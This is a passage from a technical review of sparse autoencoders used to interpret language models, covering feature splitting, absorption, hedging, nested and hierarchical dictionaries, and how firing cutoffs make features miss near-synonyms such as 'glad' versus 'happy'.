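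An SAE's cutoff rule partly determines how it divides such a shape. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out the regions where each kind of feature can fire and what this assumes about concepts. It considers concepts that flat boundaries can't separate and concepts that differ in how many dimensions they need.

| Rule | Where a feature fires | Handles curved boundaries | Handles concepts of different dimensions |
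|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | No | Yes |
| TopK | In a set of pyramid-shaped regions | To some extent | No |

A flat boundary can't separate a word from two others if it lies between them on a straight line. In a made-up example, "cool" is at (1, −1), "warm" at (1, 0) and "hot" at (1, 1). For any encoder direction, the score on "warm" is the average of the other two scores, so it can't be higher than both. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature therefore can't fire on "warm" alone. In a TopK SAE with k = 1 and a unit-length feature pointing at each word, the "warm" feature has the highest score only on "warm", so it fires only there. If "warm" were off the line at (1.5, 0), a JumpReLU feature along (1, 0) with a threshold of 1.2 could also fire on it alone.

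TopK has the opposite weakness because it uses the same number of features on every token, even though a concept that varies in only one way needs fewer features than one that varies in several. Hindupur and colleagues tested all three rules on data ranging from artificial examples to real model activations, and found that SAEs fail to recover concepts that break their assumptions. Changing the cutoff rule could therefore change which near-synonyms share a feature, even if the language model and training text stay the same.

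### How far splitting could go

Michaud and colleagues used artificial shapes to test how many features one continuous concept could take up. They trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added features, up to several dozen. Each new feature fired on a shorter arc. On higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 features. In a simulation of a dictionary with 100 million features, one common concept of this kind took up so many features that the dictionary represented only 3 million distinct concepts.

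But those points all had the same length. When Michaud and colleagues let the lengths vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped improving after about two features per dimension. The flat boundary is a likely reason, because a feature can't isolate a narrow arc if longer vectors from neighbouring arcs also pass its cutoff. In the circle example above, the word at 50 degrees scores 0.64 at length 1 and does not activate the feature, but at length 2 it scores 1.29 and does. Michaud and colleagues consider varying lengths more realistic, since a model can represent the same thing more or less strongly.

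Extreme splitting should produce large numbers of features with nearly identical decoder directions. They also looked for these in Gemma Scope and found few. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features whose closest neighbour had a similarity above 0.97, but in the SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours did not fire once across more than 250 million tokens.

This is consistent with the patches that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. An SAE can use considerably more features than a shape has dimensions without using millions, and the patches need not have similar decoder directions. Splitting the scale from "chilly" to "freezing" into just two patches could put the two words under different features. Nobody has published a count of the features that typically cover one group of synonyms.

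### Finer detail or a side effect of training?

Bricken and colleagues suggested that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover an ideal set of "true features". On this view, a model has many similar features for "P" or base64, and a small dictionary merges them because it lacks space. The broad feature is a useful summary of them, and a larger dictionary represents them in more detail. If so, a feature that fires on "happy" but not on "glad" reflects a distinction that the model makes, and the only error is in the label. The different predictions of the "the" features are good evidence for this view, at least in a one-layer model.

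The other view is that splitting happens because it lowers the loss, whatever the model's own concepts are. The two-vector example and the coloured shapes both show how. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a more extreme case, a data distribution on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features has a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best two-feature dictionary. A larger dictionary's lower loss is therefore weak evidence that its features are closer to the model's own concepts.

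Training settings can also determine whether splitting stops. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes SAEs trained on a small network that had learned three simple logic tasks, which limited how many meaningful features it could contain. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or 1, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it rose at every size tested, which the paper attributes to spurious splitting. The levelling off gives some support for a fixed set of features, but the tasks had a few clear-cut answers, so the result may not apply to meanings with no sharp boundaries between them.

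The two views can both be true of any particular feature. "Happy" and "glad" have different vectors, and the model may use the difference. The loss then favours combining that difference with the shared meaning in one feature, even though a separate feature could represent it. The evidence for combined features in GPT-2 small makes it hard to accept that larger dictionaries simply come closer to the model's basic units.

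*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, so the model may have a general concept of happiness even if we find only narrow features for it. In the two-vector example, both words contain the shared number even when no feature represents it alone.

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits their task. In tests on eight datasets, they used the single best feature to predict properties such as the language of a text or whether a review was positive. Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with dictionary size, and the pattern differed across datasets. A small dictionary may be better for detecting happiness in general, and a large one for telling "happy" from "glad", but either may group words differently from how a reader would.

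## Why does a broad feature skip particular words it should cover?

As a dictionary grows, a broad feature may keep firing on most of the words it covers but stop firing on a few that now have their own features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this absorption, because the narrow feature takes over the broad feature's direction on those words. A happiness feature might then fire on "glad", "cheerful" and "delighted" but not on "happy", and the words' meanings wouldn't explain why.

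Feature splitting can follow a simple rule. In one SAE on the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, one feature fired on tokens that start with lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with uppercase "L", so together they covered the letter. Absorption is harder to notice because the feature's label is right for nearly every word, and a reader has little reason to look for exceptions.

### Why one active feature is cheaper than two

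Let $p$ be the direction of a broad concept such as happiness, and $c$ the direction of what is specific to the word "happy". These directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The vector for "happy" is $p + c$, and for simplicity, the vector for every other happiness word is $p$. A dictionary with two features can represent these vectors exactly in two ways.

| | Separate features | Absorption |
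|---|---|---|
| Broad feature: encoder, decoder | $p$, $p$ | $p - c$, $p$ |
| "Happy" feature: encoder, decoder | $c$, $c$ | $\sqrt{2}\,c$, $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Activations on "happy" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Activations on other words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| L1 cost on "happy" | 2 | 1.41 |

With absorption, the "happy" feature reconstructs the word's whole vector, including the part that represents happiness. The L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41, and the number of active features falls from two to one, so absorption also lowers an L0 penalty. In a TopK SAE, using one fewer feature on "happy" allows another to activate, which can reduce the error elsewhere in the vector.

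For this to work, the broad feature must stay off on "happy", or the reconstruction would contain happiness twice. Its encoder therefore subtracts the direction specific to that word. The score on "happy" is then $(p - c) \cdot (p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0$, while the score on the other words is still 1. The decoder direction is still $p$. Someone who inspected the decoder, or read the texts on which the feature fires, would see what looks like a complete happiness feature, because the exception exists only in the encoder.

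Training can reach this solution gradually. If the encoder subtracts only a fraction $\delta$ of $c$, and the "happy" feature's decoder points along $c + \delta p$, the reconstruction is still perfect and the L1 cost on "happy" is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This penalty falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result without fixing the length of the decoder vectors, and the penalty then falls from 2 to 1.

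They also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. When the second occurred only with the first, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and represented the other two correctly. A similar experiment with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that shares its limit across a batch of tokens, produced the same pattern.

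A broad feature can have several exceptions if its encoder subtracts a direction for each. But real word directions overlap, so an exception for one word could affect its near-synonyms. Let "glad" be $p + g$, where $g$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $p$ with cosine similarity 0.5 to $c$. In the absorbed solution, the broad feature scores 0.5 on "glad" and the "happy" feature scores 0.71. If both have a threshold of 0.8, neither fires on "glad", even though its vector contains as much happiness as any other. Nobody appears to have looked for this side effect in a real SAE.

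### The missing "short"

To show that a feature has skipped a word, researchers have to know which words it should cover. Chanin and colleagues studied first letters because no one can dispute that "short" starts with S, whereas people can disagree about whether "content" expresses happiness. Gemma 2 2B also identifies first letters well. They gave the model two or more solved examples followed by a new word and read the activation vector at that word. Every test word was a single token, so split words could not explain the SAE's misses.

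For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property from the vectors, and picked the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. They compared the two on new words by F1 score, which combines precision (what Anthropic called specificity) and sensitivity in one number between 0 and 1. None of the more than 200 Gemma Scope SAEs, which had 16,000 or 65,000 features, matched the probes. Letter features tended to have high precision and low sensitivity in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. The best average scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, but the best L0 differed between letters.

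One feature in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", although the probe detected the S in "short" and the model could spell the word. Another feature, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, was active instead.

The "short" feature's decoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the S feature's. But the "short" feature was roughly five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. To check whether the model used this component, the researchers set features to zero one at a time and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average of the other letters. Zeroing the "short" feature lowered this relative score by more than 6, while no other feature changed it by as much as 0.5. After they removed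 the probe direction from the "short" feature's decoder, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

In the two-feature example, a low similarity of 0.12 increases the benefit of absorption. It corresponds to a word whose own direction is about eight times as long as the shared one. Separate features would then incur a penalty of 1 + 8 = 9, while a merged feature incurs 8.06. Merging saves 0.94, almost the broad feature's entire penalty, compared with 0.59 when the two parts are equally long.

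### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues then looked for such cases automatically:

1. Find the feature or features that represent a letter. A second feature counts if adding it raises the F1 score of a small classifier by more than 0.03, so the L features for upper and lower case both count.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires.
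3. Estimate the effect of removing each active feature on those words. It is a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.
4. Divide the number of cases by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ReLU and TopK SAEs that they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and ReLU SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B. They graphed the average rates but didn't give exact figures. Rates were higher in SAEs with wider dictionaries and lower L0, as the derivation predicts. A wider dictionary has more word features that can absorb a letter, and a lower L0 means that each token must be represented with fewer active features on average. Rates also varied widely between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers.

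This method probably undercounts because it ignores cases in which several features jointly represent the letter or the broad feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer, and changes at the word's position no longer affect that answer.

Absorption also makes features less reliable for controlling the model. The researchers tried to change which letter the model named by switching off one letter feature and switching on another. This worked completely for some words and not at all for others, and it worked better with 16,000 features than with 65,000.

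### Features that fire weakly

In the derivation, $p$ always has the same strength, but in real vectors its strength varies. The merged feature can't match this variation because its decoder fixes the ratio between the concept and the word. Chanin and colleagues trained another small SAE on data in which the strength of the broad concept varied. The broad feature then fired weakly on the word, which corrected the ratio. They call this weak firing partial absorption.

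| Strength of concept | Word present? | Word feature | Broad feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | Yes | 1.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | Yes | 1.26 | 0 |

The broad feature's response to the same word therefore depends on context. It may fire a little on "happy" in a sentence where the word conveys strong happiness, and not at all in a milder sentence.

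Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, revised the measure to include partial absorption and to work at every layer. They no longer remove features to see what the model does. For each word, they add up how much the letter's main features contribute along the probe direction, $M$, and how much other features contribute, $A$. If the main features supply less of the letter than the model's vector contains, the word's absorption score is

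$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

If the main features contribute 0.2 and others contribute 0.6, a word's score is 0.75. The SAE's score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

The original measure is strict, but this one may be too lenient. The published settings allow any number of absorbing features and require no minimum similarity to the probe. Since only positive contributions count, small accidental overlaps add up instead of cancelling. These overlaps can't explain the effect of L0, though, because more active features should produce more accidental overlap, and Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0.

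Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. Absorption increased with the number of features in all seven designs, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and was highest in ReLU SAEs. Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million features showed the same trend. To illustrate absorption, the paper uses made-up figures, describing a "starts with S" feature that fires on 95 per cent of S words and misses an arbitrary 5 per cent.

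### Do near-synonyms behave like first letters?

Absorption happens only when one thing implies another. The word "short" implies an initial S, but "happy" does not imply "glad", and a single position in a text can't contain both words, so there is no reason for a "happy" feature to absorb a "glad" feature. However, each word, at least in its usual sense, implies the general meaning they share. If absorption affects near-synonyms, the general happiness feature should skip those that have their own features and fire on the rest. The skipped word would often be the most common one, since common words tend to gain their own features first.

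Absorption can occur even when the narrow direction doesn't always imply the broad one. Chanin and colleagues also trained an SAE on data in which the narrow direction occurred with the broad one 95 per cent of the time and alone otherwise. The broad feature fired at 0.67 when the narrow direction was present and at 1.00 when it was not. "Happy" may well imply happiness about 95 per cent of the time, despite phrases like "a happy coincidence". "Blue" implies sadness far less often, and the experiment doesn't show whether absorption would still occur at that rate.

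The initial S is a small part of the model's representation of "short", whereas happiness is probably most of its representation of "glad". If the part particular to "glad" is half as long as the shared part, merging the two lowers the L1 penalty by 0.38, compared with 0.94 in the example above. A word that differs so little from its near-synonyms is also less likely to have its own feature, and without one there is nothing to absorb the happiness direction. Absorption should therefore be less common among close synonyms than among words that share a first letter.

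There is little direct evidence that absorption affects categories based on meaning. The best published case is in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which examines a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature consistently fired on female words, including "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a new feature responded to that name alone. "Lily" is related to "female" much as "happy" is related to happiness, so this example suggests that absorption can affect a category based on meaning. But it is one case in a very small model, and the researchers found it by inspection.

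The other semantic examples in these papers are illustrations, such as a feature for American cities that skips New York and Detroit, and one for mammals that skips pigs. The letter results show that SAEs skip words in this way, and the derivation gives good reason to expect the same with meanings. But no one appears to have published an absorption rate for a semantic category, let alone for a group of near-synonyms.

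### When the dictionary is too narrow

Absorption gets worse as the dictionary gets wider, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that small dictionaries have the opposite problem. When an SAE has room for only one of two related directions, it mixes some of the second into the feature for the first, because reconstructing both imperfectly gives a smaller squared error than reconstructing one perfectly and ignoring the other.

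They showed this with an SAE that had a single feature and data that had two directions. The broad direction occurred in 25 per cent of the data, and the narrow one occurred in a fifth of those cases. The learned feature pointed mostly along the broad direction, but its similarity to the narrow one was about a quarter of its similarity to the broad one. Raising the L1 penalty did not help, because the narrow direction never occurs without the broad one, so mixing it in doesn't make the feature fire more often.

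| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary has room for | Both the concept and the word | Only one of them |
| Cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Reconstruction error |
| Worse in | Wider dictionaries | Narrower dictionaries |
| Broad feature's encoder | Subtracts the word's direction | Adds some of it |
| Broad feature's decoder | Stays correct | Adds some of the word's direction |

Hedging and absorption should affect different near-synonyms. In the earlier example, a feature that points along $p + 0.25c$, scaled to length 1, scores 1.21 on "happy" and 0.97 on other words for happiness. With a cutoff of 1.1, it fires only on "happy". Hedging would therefore make the broad feature respond more strongly to the word whose direction has leaked into it, most likely a common one, whereas absorption would make the feature skip a common word.

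Hedging can also lower a word's score. When two directions rarely occurred together in the experiment, the single feature took on a negative component of the direction it did not represent. The directions specific to "happy" and "glad" should rarely occur together either, since the two words never share a position. A feature for "happy" in a narrow dictionary might therefore score "glad" lower than their shared meaning would justify. This is an inference from artificial data, and no one appears to have tested it on words.

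To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old features had contained parts of the new ones, this training should remove those parts, shifting the old decoder directions along the new ones more than along random directions. They measured decoders because absorption mainly changes encoders. In SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the shift was far larger in dictionaries of up to 4,096 features than in wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

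In one case, a single added feature came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use for several kinds of link, including those to style sheets. Hedging should be strongest in this kind of pair, where one feature is broad and the other is narrow.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are the best-studied repair for absorption. Bussmann and colleagues train several dictionaries inside one another. The smallest uses only the first features in the list, the next uses those and more, and the largest uses all of them. Each must reconstruct the activation vector on its own, so the loss adds up their errors:

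$$\text{loss} = \sum_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. An extra term that keeps features from going unused is left out.

In the two-feature example, suppose the happiness feature is in the inner dictionary and the "happy" feature is only in the outer one. If the happiness feature doesn't fire on "happy", the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. The "happy" feature can't reduce this error because the inner dictionary doesn't contain it. If the happiness feature fires, the error falls to 1, because only the part particular to the word is missing. Training therefore favors keeping the broad feature active on every word that expresses the concept.

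Bussmann and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with known broad and narrow directions. An ordinary SAE's broad features switched off when narrow ones were active, while a Matryoshka SAE's broad features stayed on. On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAE had clearly lower absorption at an average of 40 active features per token. Karvonen and colleagues found the same advantage in a larger comparison, and reported margins of 30 to 40 per cent over other designs on measures that include absorption. Above an average of 200 active features per token, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other designs.

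Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct vectors slightly less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with the same L0, and they take modestly longer to train. They also bring hedging back, because the inner dictionaries are very small. Chanin and colleagues argue that absorption and hedging can partly cancel, since absorption subtracts the narrow direction from the broad encoder and hedging adds it. They reduced the inner dictionaries' weight in the loss, and a weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect features on artificial data with one broad and three narrow directions.

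They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with nested dictionaries of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 features. Each dictionary had 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had a weight of about 0.32. These SAEs did better than ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on three tests of how well features isolate concepts, and still had low absorption. On a fourth test, which should measure much the same thing as one of the three, higher weights did better, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They don't expect any single set of weights to remove both faults for every feature.

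Even with nesting, wider dictionaries had lower sensitivity in the test by Tian and colleagues. One possible reason is that the loss protects a broad feature only from narrow features that first appear in a larger dictionary. In the arrangement above, 24,576 of the 32,768 features, or 75 per cent, belong only to the largest dictionary, and nothing in the loss prevents them from absorbing one another. A feature for drunkenness would probably be among them, along with any features for "drunk" and "tipsy". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that different training runs or sparsity levels will reuse the same features, so the features that avoid absorption may also vary.

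### Narrow features that depend on a broad one

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the SAE instead of encouraging it through the loss. Each top-level feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 narrower features. At most one of these can be active, and only when the top-level feature fires. The SAE represents "corgi" as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs, so a corgi feature can't fire in place of the dog feature.

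They trained this design on a billion vectors from Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in several languages. It reconstructed vectors better than an ordinary TopK SAE and needed very little extra computation. One top-level feature concerns marriage, and its strongest examples include "nuptials", "betrothed", the Serbian "svadba" and the Hindi "Shaadi". Its narrower features separate divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Someone looking for a concept would want a broad feature that covers such different words, but we can't tell from one published example how many top-level features are like it.

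The protection also applies only within a family. If "corgi" became a top-level feature instead of a narrower one under "dog", it could still absorb the dog direction. To discourage redundant top-level features, Muchane and colleagues add a penalty that pushes each feature's encoder to be perpendicular to every other feature's decoder. But absorption already satisfies that condition in the two-feature example. The broad encoder $p - c$ is perpendicular to the merged decoder $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, and the merged encoder $\sqrt{2}\,c$ is perpendicular to the broad decoder $p$. Separate features satisfy it too, so in this example the penalty does not favor them over absorption.

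## When is a word missed only because it falls below the firing cutoff?

Absorption can reduce a broad feature's score on a word to zero, but a feature whose score was already close to the cutoff can stop firing after only a small drop. In a TopK SAE, a feature can stop firing even when its score is unchanged, if enough other features' scores rise above it.

### An invented ranking

Suppose nine features in a TopK SAE have these scores on "happy" and "glad" in the same sentence, with each feature's rank in brackets.

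| Feature | Score on "happy" | Score on "glad" |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 4.2 (1) | 4.1 (1) |
| News | 3.0 (2) | 3.1 (2) |
| Female subjects | 2.4 (3) | 2.3 (3) |
| Happiness | 2.1 (4) | 2.0 (5) |
| Polite phrases | 1.9 (5) | 2.2 (4) |
| Past events | 1.2 (6) | 0.9 (8) |
| Family | 1.1 (7) | 0.8 (9) |
| Hearing | 1.0 (8) | 1.2 (6) |
| Letters | 0.9 (9) | 1.1 (7) |

If k is 4, the happiness feature fires on "happy" but not on "glad". Its score is only 0.1 lower on "glad", but the feature for polite phrases scores 0.3 higher and takes fourth place, because people often write "glad to help". The happiness feature would have dropped out of the top four even if its score had stayed at 2.1.

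A feature's margin is the distance between its score and the cutoff. On "happy", the happiness feature scores 0.2 above the best rejected feature. On "glad", it scores 0.2 below the last selected feature. So its margin changes by 0.4, and 0.3 of that comes from the competing feature's higher score. In a JumpReLU SAE, whether a feature fires depends only on its own score and threshold. The happiness feature would fire on both words with a threshold of 1.6, but would miss "glad" with a threshold of 2.05.

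### Rare features under paraphrase

The most detailed study of losses at the cutoff is *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, which Zhenting Huang and colleagues published in September 2026. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts and checked by hand that the meaning was unchanged. They measured sensitivity as the share of features active on the original text that stayed active on the paraphrase. The main tests used TopK SAEs trained on 10 million tokens at layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

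As the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 features and k rose from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of rare features (those active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of activation vectors) fell from 0.650 to 0.585. The sensitivity of features active on at least half of all vectors fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956.

To separate the two factors, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare features at each setting.

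| Factor | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Sensitivity fell steadily as k rose, while dictionary width made little difference. Reconstruction improved at the same time, with the error in the widest dictionary falling from 1.35 to 0.89. The share of texts in which the last selected feature scored less than 0.01 above the first rejected one also rose, from 10 to 27 to 54 per cent. One explanation is that a larger k moves the cutoff further down the ranking, where scores are close together and a small change can reorder them.

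However, the rare group contains different features at different settings. In a TopK autoencoder, the average feature fires on at most a fraction k/width of tokens. That is 0.26 per cent with a k of 32 and 12,288 features, but 4.2 per cent with a k of 128 and 3,072 features. As k rises, some features that fired too rarely to be counted enter the rare group, and others move from it into the next group, so some of the decline could come from comparing different features.

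The choice of texts also has a large effect. The same five SAEs with the highest settings scored 0.585 on one set of 148 text pairs and 0.467 on another set of 1,712, a difference almost twice as large as the drop from 0.650 to 0.585.

### What a thin margin can explain

Huang and colleagues sorted selected features by their margin on the original text and divided them into eight equal groups. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1 per cent of the features were lost on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6 per cent in the farthest group.

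The 94.1 per cent figure probably overstates how often active features disappear. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 295 text pairs times 128 selected features, so they seem to include every selected feature, whatever its rank or frequency. But these SAEs set negative scores to zero after selection, and at high k the last few selected features often have negative scores, so some of the "lost" features were probably never active.

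One check avoids this problem by including only features that were active on the original. It used 9,174 feature activations from a public Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B.

| Margin on the original | Average margin, original → paraphrase | Features lost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.10 → −0.34 | 62% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.37 → −0.02 | 48% |
| 0.5 to 1.4 | 0.94 → 0.54 | 29% |
| 1.4 to 3.1 | 2.13 → 1.68 | 11% |
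| 3.1 to 7.6 | 4.70 → 3.95 | 4% |
| Above 7.6 | 16.46 → 15.50 | 2% |

In the first four groups, the average score fell by about 0.4, whether the feature started just above its threshold or well above it. Features that started just above the threshold were therefore more likely to drop below it. Part of the fall would occur between any two texts with the same meaning, because selecting features that fired on the first text favours those whose scores happened to be high there.

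Overall, the paraphrases switched off about 24 per cent of these features. The quarter of features with the smallest margins above the firing threshold accounted for 56 per cent of the losses. In the other 44 per cent, activations had to fall further, so closeness to the threshold explains those losses less well.

Thin margins predict losses almost by definition, because a feature goes silent when its margin shrinks by more than its original size. Huang and colleagues derive that if paraphrasing changes all margins by similar amounts, the features with the thinnest margins must disappear most often. How well margins predict losses is more informative. When one lost feature and one retained feature from layer 8 of GPT-2 were compared, the lost one had the thinner margin about 73 per cent of the time. In six other layers, the figure was 75 to 85 per cent.

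A word's score can fall just below the cutoff for several reasons. "Glad" may express happiness less strongly than "happy", a narrower feature may have partly absorbed the happiness direction, or the encoder may give the more common word a higher score. The cutoff is the main cause only if the model represents the concept about equally strongly in both words and a slightly lower cutoff would have let the feature fire.

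A feature that stops firing after a paraphrase may also be working correctly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some infrequent features may track wording or grammar that a paraphrase changes. In one of their examples, "favorite color" becomes "most cherished color", and a feature drops from rank 128 to 205. If the feature represented the word "favorite", it should stop firing when that word is replaced. The example doesn't show whether it did represent that word, and the researchers caution that features in this set often had negative scores on the original, so this one may never have been active.

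### Averages over whole texts

In the GPT-2 experiments, Huang and colleagues averaged the activation vectors of up to 64 tokens into one vector for each text and applied the SAE to that average, rather than to individual words. Because an encoder score is a weighted sum, a feature's score on the average vector equals the average of its scores on the separate tokens. If a happiness feature scores 2.1 on "happy" and −1 on each of 19 other tokens, its average score is −0.85, so it does not fire on the text even though it would fire on the word.

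The method therefore favours features with moderate scores across many tokens over features that respond strongly to one word. It also dilutes the effect of a synonym, because replacing one word in a 20-token text changes the average by only a twentieth of the total change at that position and later ones.

A control experiment suggests that averaging affects the results considerably. About 69 per cent of the rare features active on a text were also active on its paraphrase, but 45 per cent were active on a paraphrase of some other text. That is surprisingly high for unrelated text, because these features fire on at most 5 per cent of the vectors used to measure frequency. Many of them may respond to something that averaged vectors have in common, and such a feature can stay active on a paraphrase without responding to the text's meaning.

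### Training features to keep their rank

Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem with an extra loss term, which they call pairwise rank stabilization. During training, it takes each feature $i$ active on an original text and compares its score on the paraphrase, $a_i(x')$, with a smoothed average $B(x')$ of the features ranked just below the cutoff there:

$$\text{extra loss} = \lambda \cdot \text{average over } i \text{ of } \max\bigl(0,\; 0.01 - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\bigr)$$

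The term is zero once the feature's score is at least 0.01 higher than the scores of these other features. In the ranking above, the term would raise the happiness feature's score on "glad" relative to the features near the cutoff.

Rare-feature sensitivity rose from 0.585 to 0.707 on the texts used to choose the settings and from 0.467 to 0.555 on held-out texts, where the reconstruction error barely changed. The cutoff stayed just as crowded, so the gain came from changing which features were selected. A different loss term that widened the gap at the cutoff halved the share of crowded cases, but sensitivity fell to 0.428 and the reconstruction error quadrupled. Crowding therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the result with this loss term is hard to interpret because it damaged the SAE as a whole.

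A simpler term achieved more than half of the gain, reaching 0.655. It rewards an SAE for activating the same features on both texts, without considering the cutoff. In other models, rank stabilization helped little or not at all. Sensitivity rose from 0.929 to 0.946 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where 74 per cent of cases were crowded, but fell from 0.647 to 0.639 in Gemma 2 9B, where 19 per cent were. The researchers suggest that rank stabilization can help more when the cutoff is crowded.

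A more serious doubt is that much of the improvement may come from features firing more readily on any text. After the repair, the share of features that stayed active on the true paraphrase rose from 69.0 to 75.5 per cent, but in the control with mismatched texts, the share active on an unrelated paraphrase also rose, from 45.2 to 50.7 per cent. The gap between the two grew by only one percentage point. Features that fire more readily on any text would be more sensitive to "glad" but would also cause more false alarms.

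### Why another study found the opposite

Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider and rose slightly with L0. Huang and colleagues found that width hardly mattered in GPT-2 and that sensitivity fell as k rose. The findings on L0 and k seem to conflict, since k sets an upper limit on L0, but the studies differ in several ways.

| | Tian and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
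|---|---|---|
| SAE designs | JumpReLU in the main test, seven designs in a smaller one | TopK in the main tests |
| Firing frequency | About 0.01% of tokens on average in a dictionary of a million features | 0.5–5% of vectors for "rare" features |
| Original texts | Mostly the feature's strongest examples | Any text on which the feature is active |
| New texts | New content, usually with the same key word | Same content in different words |
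| What the SAE receives | A separate vector for each token | One average vector for each text |

SAE design can't fully explain the conflict, because the smaller test by Tian and colleagues included TopK SAEs and showed the same two trends, though the L0 trend was noisy.

Frequency could matter more than the GPT-2 results suggest. A "rare" feature in GPT-2 fires at least 50 times as often as the average feature in a million-feature Gemma Scope dictionary. The GPT-2 averages also leave out features that fall below the 0.5 per cent limit, which in the largest SAEs were about 8,800 of the 11,900 that fired at all. If added width mainly creates fragile features that fire very rarely, Huang and colleagues would miss much of the effect of width. Their Gemma results fit this, since sensitivity fell from 0.672 to 0.647 when they increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features and kept k at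 64.

The choice of original texts could explain the disagreement over L0. In the invented ranking, with a k of 4, three of the four features active on "happy" are also active on "glad", a sensitivity of 75 per cent. With a k of 7, the happiness feature is active on both words, but the features for past events and family are now active on "happy" and not on "glad". Sensitivity therefore falls to 71 per cent (five of seven) across all the features active on "happy", but rises from 75 to 100 per cent for the four strongest.

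A higher k thus makes strong features less likely to drop out of the top k, but it also adds weak features that drop out easily. Tian and colleagues mostly started from a feature's strongest examples, and they excluded features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of those examples. Huang and colleagues included features that had only just reached the top k. So both trends could be correct. However, the example assumes that scores stay the same when k changes, whereas a real SAE trained with a different k would learn different features. No one appears to have run both tests on the same SAEs.

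For synonyms, whether a particular happiness feature that scores high on "happy" also fires on "glad" matters more than the average over all active features. If the feature's score on "glad" stays the same, a larger k can only make it more likely to fire, because it lowers the cutoff. The average can fall even as this feature becomes more reliable.

### What a one-step encoder can miss

A score can also be low because the encoder computes it poorly. In that case, the dictionary contains the right feature and the activation vector contains its direction, but the encoder's single weighted sum doesn't detect it.

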